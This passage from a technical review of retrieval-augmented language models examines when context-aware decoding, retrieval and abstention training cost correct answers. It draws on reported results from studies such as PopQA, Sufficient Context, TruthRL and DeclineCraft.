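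Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", which is a false answer. Mistral-7B sometimes produced strings of underscores. Agreement scores fell steeply for all three models between τ = 0.75 and τ = 2, from 82% to 21% for Llama3-8B. Exact match counts a false answer and a string of underscores as the same error, so the fall doesn't measure how many more false statements a user would read.

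Using a model as the judge doesn't settle whether CAD helps. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers by meaning, and CAD still lowered Llama3-8B's score on TriviaQA from 88.6% to 55.8%. Lee and colleagues scored the same free-form answers in different ways and found that whether CAD helped on average depended on the scorer. It raised the average by 1.7 points under token F1 and by 1.1 with a Gemma judge, but lowered it by 1.5 with a Qwen judge.

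The implementation also matters. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that CoCoA raised Llama3-8B's exact-match score on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 49.3%. Jiang and colleagues ran nominally the same method on the same model and dataset, and the score fell from 31.6% to 22.2%. Even the baselines differ by 13 points, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

### Losses when the document is right

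The bottom row of the log-odds table suggests that CAD should break some right answers even when every document is correct. Yuan and colleagues found this on Natural Questions. They divided the questions by whether the model could answer them without the document. In their terms, a question it couldn't answer is a conflict, which here corresponds to the correction state, and one it could answer corresponds to agreement. For Llama2-13B:

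| Subset | Share of questions | Change with CAD | Change with COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | 76.8% | +2.08 | +1.43 |
| Right prior | 23.2% | −5.55 | −0.68 |
| All | 100% | +0.31 | +0.94 |

CAD's gain of 0.31 points is the weighted sum of a modest gain on questions where the model's prior was wrong and a larger loss on the rest. If the changes within each subset stayed the same, CAD would stop helping overall once fewer than about 73% of the questions had wrong priors. The share for this model was only four points higher.

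Yuan and colleagues also varied the share of conflicts directly. When they created conflicts by swapping answers in the passages, CAD did far worse than ordinary decoding with no conflicts and improved as the share rose. With natural conflicts, it showed no such improvement. On a set of only swapped passages, CAD gained 7.09 points for the same model, more than three times its gain on natural conflicts. They conclude that a good result on swapped passages alone doesn't establish that a decoding method works.

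Other tests show the same opposing effects. On questions designed to have no conflict, *AdaCAD* reports that CAD did about 24% worse than ordinary decoding, while AdaCAD roughly matched it. Zhou and colleagues built ConflictKG, a test in which half the passages contain an altered fact and the reference answer follows the passage. CAD raised Llama3-8B's overall accuracy there from 67.9% to 68.4%. Accuracy rose 7.8 points on altered passages and fell 6.8 points on unaltered ones. With Llama2-7B, CAD raised the average over six datasets by 1.3 points even though accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 81.4% to 58.5%.

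DCRD avoided most of these losses. It raised Llama3-8B's score from 58.3% to 73.8% on altered passages and from 77.5% to 85.0% on unaltered ones. DCRD uses ordinary decoding whenever it predicts no conflict, so the gain on unaltered passages must come from questions that its classifier wrongly labelled as conflicts. Because the reference answers follow the passage, the gain on altered passages measures greater faithfulness to false text.

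Lee and colleagues give the most detailed count. They tuned the strength of each method on separate questions, then tested six models on ordinary passages and on passages altered to support a false answer. The last two columns compare each method's answers with those from ordinary sampling.

| Method | Score change, altered passages | Score change, ordinary passages | Wrong answers fixed, altered passages | Right answers broken, ordinary passages |
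|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| COIECD | +7.7 | −1.9 | 21.6% | 11.9% |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 31.2% | 0.0% |

On altered passages, "fixed" means the model switched to the answer in the passage, which is usually false. On ordinary passages, AdaCAD broke nearly 4% of the right answers, although its score makes it look harmless. CAD's loss was largest where the model had given its answer a high probability without the passage, as expected from the log-odds line. The tuning probably explains why CAD's average loss is so much smaller here than in studies that fixed α at 1.

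Accept-or-Repair, Lee and colleagues' own method, first produces an ordinary answer and keeps it if the words occur in the passage. Otherwise it tries CAD and then a related method, and prefers a replacement that does occur in the passage. On ordinary passages it made only 4 of 24,639 right answers wrong, but its check would do serious harm with a false document. On NQ-Swap it flagged for replacement 99.5% of the answers that matched the unaltered passage, which are mostly true answers that the model had remembered despite the false passage. Lee and colleagues warn that support from a passage doesn't establish that an answer is true, and they ran no test in which the model should reject the passage.

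### Documents that don't help

A model can also abandon a correct answer because of a document that adds nothing useful, which Tao and Agrawal call "neutral regression". They asked when the United States normalised relations with China, and the model correctly answered January 1, 1979. When they added a document mentioning a major announcement in 1978, the answer changed to 1978 under ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA.

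Lee and colleagues' own method, No-Worse CAD, reuses the no-document distribution whenever the distributions with and without the document are close and the model is confident without the document. If this happens at every token, greedy decoding gives exactly the answer it would have given without the document. This guarantee doesn't apply when a misleading document moves the distribution a long way. In their tests, the method made few correct answers wrong, mostly because it changed few answers.

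Tao and Agrawal tested subsets of 300 questions. For documents that shouldn't affect the answer, they kept only questions the model had already answered correctly and confidently, so its accuracy could only fall. This is a sensible way to detect harm but can't show the net effect of adding documents. They found losses in open models and in two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, particularly with misleading documents. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide the token probabilities that CAD needs, so its models used ordinary decoding. Newer and larger models may therefore have the same problem even without CAD.

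Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, made the broadest comparison. They applied seven techniques to 11 models, from GPT2-XL to GPT-4.1, using each technique only on models that could support it. The techniques were fine-tuning, prompting, a multi-agent set-up in which the model checks relevance and faithfulness separately, COIECD, another contrastive decoder called ACD, and two versions of a method called PH3 that suppresses parts of the model linked either to its context or to its memory. They left out CAD itself. The questions came from three datasets:

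- CounterFact: simple invented conflicts, such as a sentence placing Barack Obama's birth in France
- Natural Questions, with original, altered and irrelevant Wikipedia passages
- DRUID: claims to fact-check, with evidence from the internet

Each dataset has relevant ("gold"), conflicting and irrelevant contexts. With gold and conflicting contexts, a technique succeeds if the model gives the answer the context supports, even if that answer is false. With irrelevant contexts, it succeeds if the model keeps the answer it gave without context, even if that answer was wrong.

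On Natural Questions and DRUID, the techniques barely changed the average score across models and context types. The version of PH3 that favours the context improved results on conflicting contexts and made them clearly worse on irrelevant ones. ACD did roughly the opposite. The average score doesn't show these substantial and opposing changes in the model's behaviour.

On CounterFact, every model that didn't already have a perfect score on the conflicting contexts reached nearly 100% with prompting, fine-tuning or the context-favouring PH3. The same techniques brought no comparable gain on the other two datasets. CounterFact's contexts are single short sentences, and repeating one is apparently much easier for a model than using a real passage well.

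No technique was best for every type of context. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 74% success with relevant contexts (gold and conflicting together) and 46% with irrelevant ones. The multi-agent set-up on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 59% and 73%, respectively. The DRUID figures for irrelevant contexts deserve little weight, because only about 17 of its 4,302 test questions (0.4%) have irrelevant contexts.

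### When the context is known to be reliable

The case for CAD is that it was designed to override the model's prior with what Shi and colleagues call "reliable and trusted information". In summarization, readers judge the summary against the source text, so it is a mistake for the model to rely on its memory instead. On a set of news articles, CAD raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. A company's current price list is similar, since the model can't have learned the prices in training and the list is correct by definition.

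This defence makes the resistance subset irrelevant to those uses, but it doesn't remove the losses on agreement questions, which Yuan and colleagues found with correct passages. CAD therefore needs both a reliable document and a model whose prior is wrong or missing on a large share of the questions.

The original CAD paper already contained a sign of this problem. CAD improved results on Natural Questions for all six of the older models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose baseline scores were between 22% and 32%. It lowered scores for both FLAN-T5 models, which started above 80%, with the larger one falling from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attributed the drop to FLAN-T5 having trained on that dataset. CAD is less likely to help a model that has already learned the answers, and more likely to make its results worse.

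Few working systems can guarantee correct documents, because a search engine chooses them. Yuan and colleagues tested CAD with the top search result in place of the correct passage, using questions the model couldn't answer alone, where CAD should help most. CAD answered 16.2% correctly, and ordinary decoding answered 16.8%.

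## For which questions does retrieval make answers worse?

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of three commercial retrieval systems, retrieval cut the share of wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%. But when the search doesn't find a passage with the answer, a model may fail to give a correct answer that it would have given without retrieval, even with ordinary decoding. Researchers have found these losses by grouping questions by how well known their subject is and by whether the retrieved text is enough to answer them.

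### Well-known and obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object, and turned them into questions with templates such as "In what city was [subject] born?". They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, an easily obtained stand-in for how often the training data mentions the subject. Older question sets such as Natural Questions mostly concern popular subjects, so they can't be used to measure performance on obscure ones.

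Each of ten models answered the questions alone and then with one paragraph from Wikipedia. Later work also uses two of the retrievers that chose this paragraph, BM25 and Contriever. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Contriever is a dense retriever, which uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

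Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly from memory, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model that retrieved text with Contriever did better. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

Over the whole test, Contriever raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%. It fixed 17% of all answers and broke 10%, so GPT-3 lost about 29% of the answers it had got right alone. Mallen and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved paragraph contained a correct answer. It did for 88% of the fixed answers and for only 14% of the broken ones. Their percentages together imply this breakdown:

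| GPT-3's prior | Retrieved paragraph | Share of questions | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Contains the answer | 21% | 93% |
| Right | Lacks the answer | 13% | 32% |
| Wrong | Contains the answer | 20% | 74% |
| Wrong | Lacks the answer | 46% | 4% |

When the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer, GPT-3 correctly answered only about a third of the questions it could answer without retrieval. These questions make up about an eighth of the test but account for 86% of the answers that retrieval turned from right to wrong. The table also implies that Contriever found the answer to about 63% of the questions GPT-3 could already answer, but to only 31% of the others.

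### Retrieving only when needed

Mallen and colleagues used this division in a method they call adaptive retrieval, which retrieves a passage only if the subject's popularity is below a threshold. For each type of relationship, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a development set. Their best version combined Contriever with GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passage. It answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. For comparison, a rule that always picked the better of GPT-3's answers with and without Contriever would score 24 + 10 + 17 = 51%.

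The right threshold depends on the model. Small models almost always did better with retrieval, so the rule helped them little. GPT-3 needed BM25 retrieval for only 40% of the questions.

A rule that skips retrieval for popular subjects can fail when a fact about one of them changes. Argentina's Wikipedia article has many readers, so the rule would probably skip retrieval for the World Cup question and leave the outdated answer "Two" uncorrected.

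Famous subjects also have obscure facts, so in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built WiTQA, a set of 14,837 questions, to separate the popularity of a subject from that of a fact. For each question, they counted how often the opening sections of Wikipedia articles mention the subject, and how often those sections mention it together with the relationship being asked about. Models' accuracy rose steadily with both counts but not with page views, which suggests that page views are the cruder measure.

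When asked where George H. W. Bush was educated, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale University from memory. BM25 then retrieved a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, and GPT-3.5 changed its answer to "Texas A&M University".

Dividing both counts at their medians gives four groups of questions. When the subject and the fact were both common, the GPT models answered over 80% correctly without retrieval. When both were rare, even these models did poorly, and retrieval generally helped. Rare facts about common subjects were the hardest for the retrievers. BM25's top passage contained the answer to fewer than 60% of these questions, because many passages mention the subject and few mention the fact. The larger models did at least as well on them from memory as with retrieval. Using both counts to decide when to retrieve improved accuracy by up to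 10.1%.

Some of the loss that Maekawa and colleagues measured comes from abstentions rather than a rise in false statements. When given an unhelpful passage, the GPT models often replied that the context didn't provide the information.

### The retriever's own weak spots

The models in these studies are long out of date, but work from 2026 helps to explain the pattern. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, divided PopQA into three groups by how frequent the subject is and tested GPT-3.5 with several retrievers, including a new one of their own. These are its exact-match scores, in percent:

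| Retriever | Rare subjects | Infrequent subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| BM25 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Contriever | 29.7 | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| RPDR | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |

Retrieval with BM25 raised the score by 7.8 points on rare subjects but lowered it by 7.7 points on frequent ones. Contriever and RPDR raised the score in all three frequency groups, so the losses on frequent subjects came largely from the choice of retriever.

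Dense retrievers have the opposite weakness to BM25 and do worse on questions about rare subjects. NV-Embed, a strong recent dense retriever, put the answer in its top ten passages for 89.9% of questions about frequent subjects but only 55.0% of questions about rare ones, where BM25 reached 62.6%. Contriever, another dense retriever, returned a passage about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch, when asked where the eleventh-century pope John XIX was born. Dense retrievers see few examples of such names in training and tend to match the common word "John". Zhang and colleagues trained RPDR on additional questions about rare subjects, which raised the share of these questions with the answer in the top ten passages to 74.5%. A classifier that chose between RPDR and BM25 for each question raised it to 79.1%.

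Some subjects are hard to retrieve for other reasons. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dense retrievers could find an entity's paragraph from a related entity, such as a particular church from the paragraph on Romanesque architecture. On average, Contriever ranked the right paragraph in the top 50 of 800 about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The failures were partly predictable from the embeddings before anyone had asked a question. Adding background text to documents about the entities most at risk of being missed improved all eight retrievers. Page views alone probably wouldn't identify these entities.

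Retrieval also helps less when the model is better. In *EAR* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 83.0% on multiple-choice questions without retrieval, and no retrieval setting beat that. A Mistral model gained two to three points from one retrieval method, but the differences between methods in the study were not statistically significant.

For longer answers, popularity may be a poor guide to when a model can do without documents. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models for everything they knew about an entity, without retrieval, and checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. They grouped entities by how many statements Wikidata holds about them:

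| GPT-5.4 | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of its statements that the references supported) | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Recall (share of reference facts that it stated) | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |

GPT-5.4 recalled more about well-known entities, but a larger share of its statements about them lacked support. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, since the references are incomplete. The prompt also suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as five for others, which may have led the model to include facts it was less likely to get right. For DeepSeek V3.2, in contrast, both recall and the share of supported statements rose with popularity. Still, skipping retrieval could be sensible for a question about a famous person's birthplace but a mistake for a whole biography.

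### Sufficient context

Popularity is only an indirect sign of whether retrieval will help. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) looked at the retrieved text instead. They call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if the information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

A passage can be highly relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage about broken links and mistyped addresses is relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

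Under this definition, context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. For example, a leaflet with an outdated dose is sufficient context for a question about the dose. This lets a rater assign the label without knowing the right answer, so a working system can use the label too.

Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater. They prompted it with the definition and one worked example, and instructed it to break the question into steps, answer each step from the passages and then give a label of 1 or 0. Its labels agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test items, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer agreed with the human labels 81% of the time.

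The same 115 items give the clearest breakdown of what models do in each case. People had labelled 63 of the contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. Each cell gives the percentages right, abstained and wrong:

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
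| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Three of the four models gave false answers to more than a third of the questions with insufficient context. But the two columns cover different questions, and the ones with insufficient context may be harder. Measuring the effect of the context itself requires testing the models on the same questions without context.

There is less evidence on which questions get worse answers with retrieval. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was tested on Musique, a set of questions that each combine several facts. Without retrieval, it answered 6.6% correctly, abstained on 29.8% and answered 63.6% incorrectly. With retrieval, those shares were 28.8%, 11.8% and 59.4%. On balance, most of the gain in correct answers came from fewer abstentions, and the share of wrong answers fell only slightly. Larger models also abstained less when given documents.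 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no context and 66.1% when given insufficient context. The first figure covers all the questions and the second only a subset, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large for the change of questions to explain. The share of questions with insufficient context ranged from about 23% to 56% across the study's three main datasets, so even if all of Gemma's errors without context had been in that subset, its error rate there would have been at most 45%.

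### Right answers from insufficient context

On those three datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still correctly answered between 33% and 61% of the questions with insufficient context. Often the model could answer from its training alone. In other cases it guessed a yes-or-no question correctly, or picked the intended meaning of an ambiguous one. Sometimes the context supplied one missing step. For example, one question concerns the role that an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text named the film's actresses, but the role had to come from the model's training. Errors by the rater or the judge account for some of the rest.

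Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. On Musique, the rater labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. GPT-4o answered 61.4% of these correctly and 83.4% of the others. That makes about 71 correct answers per 100 questions, of which the rule would discard 34.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. A simple statistical model uses both to predict whether the answer is false, and the system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a chosen threshold. At the same coverage, accuracy on answered questions was up to 10% higher than when using the model's estimate alone. The benefit was smaller in other cases, and the label gave no benefit for Gemma on Musique.

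### Newer models

In tests, newer models also give false answers when evidence is missing, although the tests define missing evidence differently. *IRB* (2026) reports that leading models were highly reliable when the retriever found the right text and much less reliable when it didn't. Models that reason at length before answering made fewer errors when the right text was missing. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models invented plausible details when the evidence was insufficient. The opposite error was also common. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information, and a large Qwen3 model on 12.0%. An earlier study, *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), adds little on current models because it again used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

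*Why RAGs Hallucinate* included 18 questions designed to expose gaps in the documents, and put each question to every system three times. The system built on Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Of the Gemini system's answers, 33 were true, but the test scores them as errors because the system should have abstained. On these questions, the test therefore measures faithfulness to the documents rather than factuality.

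### Choosing between the two divisions

A system can look up a subject's popularity before retrieval, and the figure is the same for every model. Popularity works well for questions about a single named subject but is harder to use for questions that link several facts. A system can judge whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question only after retrieval, and this takes another model call, but the judgment reflects what the retriever found.

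Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, provide some evidence that it is worth looking at the retrieved passages before deciding whether to use them. They tried to predict how much retrieval would improve each answer from an open model, Falcon3-10B. Predictors based only on the question's words and how common they are in the document collection were useless. Predictors trained on the retrieved passages did better, and those that also used the model's answers did best. Using retrieval only where a predictor expected a benefit gave better answers than always using it. They didn't test page views, so this doesn't refute the PopQA rule.

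The two divisions also suggest different remedies. If a method loses correct answers on popular subjects, its designers can skip retrieval for those subjects or replace the retriever. If it gives false answers when the context is insufficient, they can search again, reorder the passages or make the system abstain more readily. Neither division can be used to detect a document that is wrong. In *RAGStress* (2026), corrupting the meaning of passages made models fail on between 25% and 72% of the questions they had answered correctly with clean passages.

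Combining the two ideas seems useful because, in the PopQA counts, most of the answers that retrieval broke came from questions the model could already answer correctly and for which the passage lacked the answer. *URAG* (2026) makes one of these two splits by testing each model without retrieval and separating the questions it got right from those it got wrong. Retrieval can only lower accuracy in the first group and only raise it in the second, so the net effect depends on the sizes of the groups.

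Joren and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain when context was insufficient. They fine-tuned the Mistral model on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. Abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and false answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers alone had eliminated abstentions, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but far too little to offset the rest of the training.

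## Does training a model to abstain also cost it answers it knew?

The Mistral model that Joren and colleagues fine-tuned ended up answering almost every question. Training designed for abstention, by contrast, usually makes a model abstain far more often, but some of the new abstentions replace correct answers. A count of false statements doesn't show this loss, because an abstention is never false.

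### Training and thresholds

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to make a model abstain: abstention training, which builds the decision into the model's weights, and selective answering, which leaves the model unchanged and withholds some of its answers afterwards.

R-Tuning, an abstention training method from 2024, first has the model answer a set of training questions. It then fine-tunes the model on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. In tests, an answer the model marks as unsure counts as an abstention.

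TruthRL (2026) uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when p is above 0.5, so in theory the model should learn to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

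In selective answering, the model answers every question, a separate estimator gives each answer a confidence score, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried four estimators:

- the average log-probability of the answer's tokens
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true
- semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as low confidence
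- a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct

### Risk at matched coverage

The threshold sets both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate among those answers). Suppose a model's answers to ten questions, sorted from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. A threshold that lets through only the first three gives 30% coverage and 0% risk. Letting through six gives 60% coverage and a risk of 1 in 6, or 17%. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a lower curve is better. Training a model to abstain fixes which questions it answers, so the model gives a single point instead of a curve.

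Zhang and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show why one score isn't enough:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 99% | 90% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Share of all questions answered falsely | 0.05% | 8% |

Model A gives far fewer false answers and Model B far more correct ones, but we can't tell from these numbers which is better at choosing when to abstain. Model B might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions answered falsely. To compare the two approaches fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for selective answering to match the trained model's coverage, then compare the risks. They call this matched coverage.

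### The six transitions

The table of fixed and broken answers has two outcomes after the mitigation. Abstention adds a third, which makes six possible transitions. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions before and after abstention training:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 52 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 10 | 24 | 40 |
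| Total | 58 | 12 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage is 70% and risk is 12 / 70 = 17.1%. Wrong answers fell from 40 to 12 because the model fixed six, broke two and withheld 24:

wrong after = wrong before − (fixed − broken) − wrong answers withheld

Let N be the number of questions, c the coverage and r₀ the error rate before training. The model answers cN questions after training and abstains on the other (1 − c)N. Dividing every term by cN gives

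risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

Zhang and colleagues call G_ans answering ability and G_dis distinguishing ability. G_ans is (fixed − broken) / cN, and G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the model had previously answered wrongly. In the example, G_ans is 4 / 70 = 5.7% and G_dis is 24 / 30 = 80%. The formula gives 57.1 − 5.7 − 34.3 = 17.1%, as expected.

When two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, they share r₀ and c, so any difference in risk must come from G_ans or G_dis. Selective answering doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero. If it withheld 30 answers in the example and 24 of them were wrong, it would leave 54 right and 16 wrong, a risk of 22.9%. The trained model's risk is 5.7 points lower, entirely because it answers better.

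The model in the example also lost correct answers in two ways that the risk doesn't separate. It abstained on six questions it used to get right, a tenth of its correct answers, and it now answers two others wrongly. A G_dis of 80% means that 20% of abstentions replaced correct answers. G_dis is best compared with r₀, since withholding answers at random would give about 40% here.

### Where TruthRL's advantage came from

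Zhang and colleagues applied this split to TruthRL with three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) and three sets of factual questions, all without documents. The table gives averages over the nine combinations, with selective answering at TruthRL's coverage:

| Method | G_ans | G_dis |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | +5.07% | 84.3% |
| Selective answering, log-probability | 0 | 59.5% |
| Selective answering, P(True) | 0 | 74.8% |
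| Selective answering, semantic entropy | 0 | 84.6% |

A semantic entropy threshold on the original model detects errors as well as TruthRL does. TruthRL appears to have learned to recognize its own errors when it is compared with a weaker estimator. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, and G_ans was positive in all nine cases. Lower risk after abstention training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned when to abstain.

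Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly and applied a threshold afterwards. With the probe as the estimator, mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. This small advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B. For the other two models, mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. R-Tuning had a mean risk of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for a semantic entropy threshold on the untrained model.

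About 16% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced correct answers. That sounds modest, but the loss is much larger as a share of what the model knew. The published risks and coverages imply these results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages of all questions except in the last column:

| Questions | Right / wrong before | Right / wrong / abstained after | Share of right answers that became abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
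| TriviaQA | 67 / 33 | 66 / 12 / 22 | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 37 / 63 | 32 / 19 / 50 | 20% |
| PopQA | 22 / 78 | 14 / 6 / 80 | 39% |

The other two models have the same pattern. TruthRL replaced between 4% and 6% of right answers with abstentions on TriviaQA, and between 21% and 39% on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. When a model gets most questions of a certain kind wrong, it learns to abstain on nearly all of them, including the ones it knows. The training may still be worthwhile on PopQA, because it also removed more than 90% of the two Qwen models' false answers and about 80% of Llama's.

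At the same coverage, selective answering withholds about as many correct answers as TruthRL, since its G_dis is about the same. But lowering its threshold can recover those answers. Adding a threshold to TruthRL can only withhold more, because the model produces no answer when it abstains.

### When a small reward produces mass refusal

In theory, a developer could control coverage during training by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining s, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + s) / 2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. But Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage varied by less than five points across these three rewards in eight of nine cases. In a separate test, coverage stayed near 100% at a reward of −1 and dropped abruptly at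 −0.9, where the model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a more extreme case of this in search agents, models that search repeatedly before they answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use Wikipedia searches to answer questions that combine several facts. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a false answer earned 0. With no reward for refusing, the agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly and refused 1.7%. With a refusal reward of only 0.05, it refused 99.9% and answered none correctly.

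Here too, refusing should be the better choice only when the chance of being right is below 5%. The study's explanation is that refusing is much easier to learn than a multi-step search. An agent that can't yet search well gains little by trying, and once it refuses everything, it no longer gets the practice it needs to improve.

The collapse didn't occur when the agent first learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a stronger model. A fixed refusal reward then exchanged correct answers for fewer false ones. The last row of this table uses a reward set separately for each question:

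| Refusal reward | Right | Refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Set per question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The researchers set the reward for refusing each training question according to how often a version of the agent trained without refusals answered it correctly. The agent earned little for refusing questions that this version usually got right. The method also lowered the reward whenever the agent refused more often than expected. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, it gave about the same share of false answers (28% against 27%) and four percentage points more correct ones. So some of the loss of correct answers can be avoided by changing how the model is trained.

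Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The same mix had little effect on an agent that had already learned to search, which refused only 1.8%.

### DeclineCraft

The questions in these studies all have answers, so every abstention gives up a possible correct answer. Measuring the benefit of abstention also requires questions the system can't answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents such a test, built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The retriever can search only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. A model wrote 700 answerable questions from those pages and 300 unanswerable ones from pages created later, when the game had new items. One unanswerable question is how many armor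 points copper horse armor provides. The retriever finds pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but the copper version wasn't added until July 2025.

A model may have seen a page in training even if the page is kept out of the search, so Thakur and colleagues also asked the 300 questions without retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy, 19.8%, and its training data ends before any of the new pages existed. They infer that models were guessing from older rules of the game.

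The main score is the correct abstention rate, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model acknowledges that it lacks the answer. Accuracy covers only the answerable questions, and a partly correct answer gets half credit. The study tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step thinking, for 40 configurations in total. The models include small ones from OpenAI and Google but none of either company's largest.

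Three further models had special training to abstain. These are their results with one round of retrieval, next to the models they started from:

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
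| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

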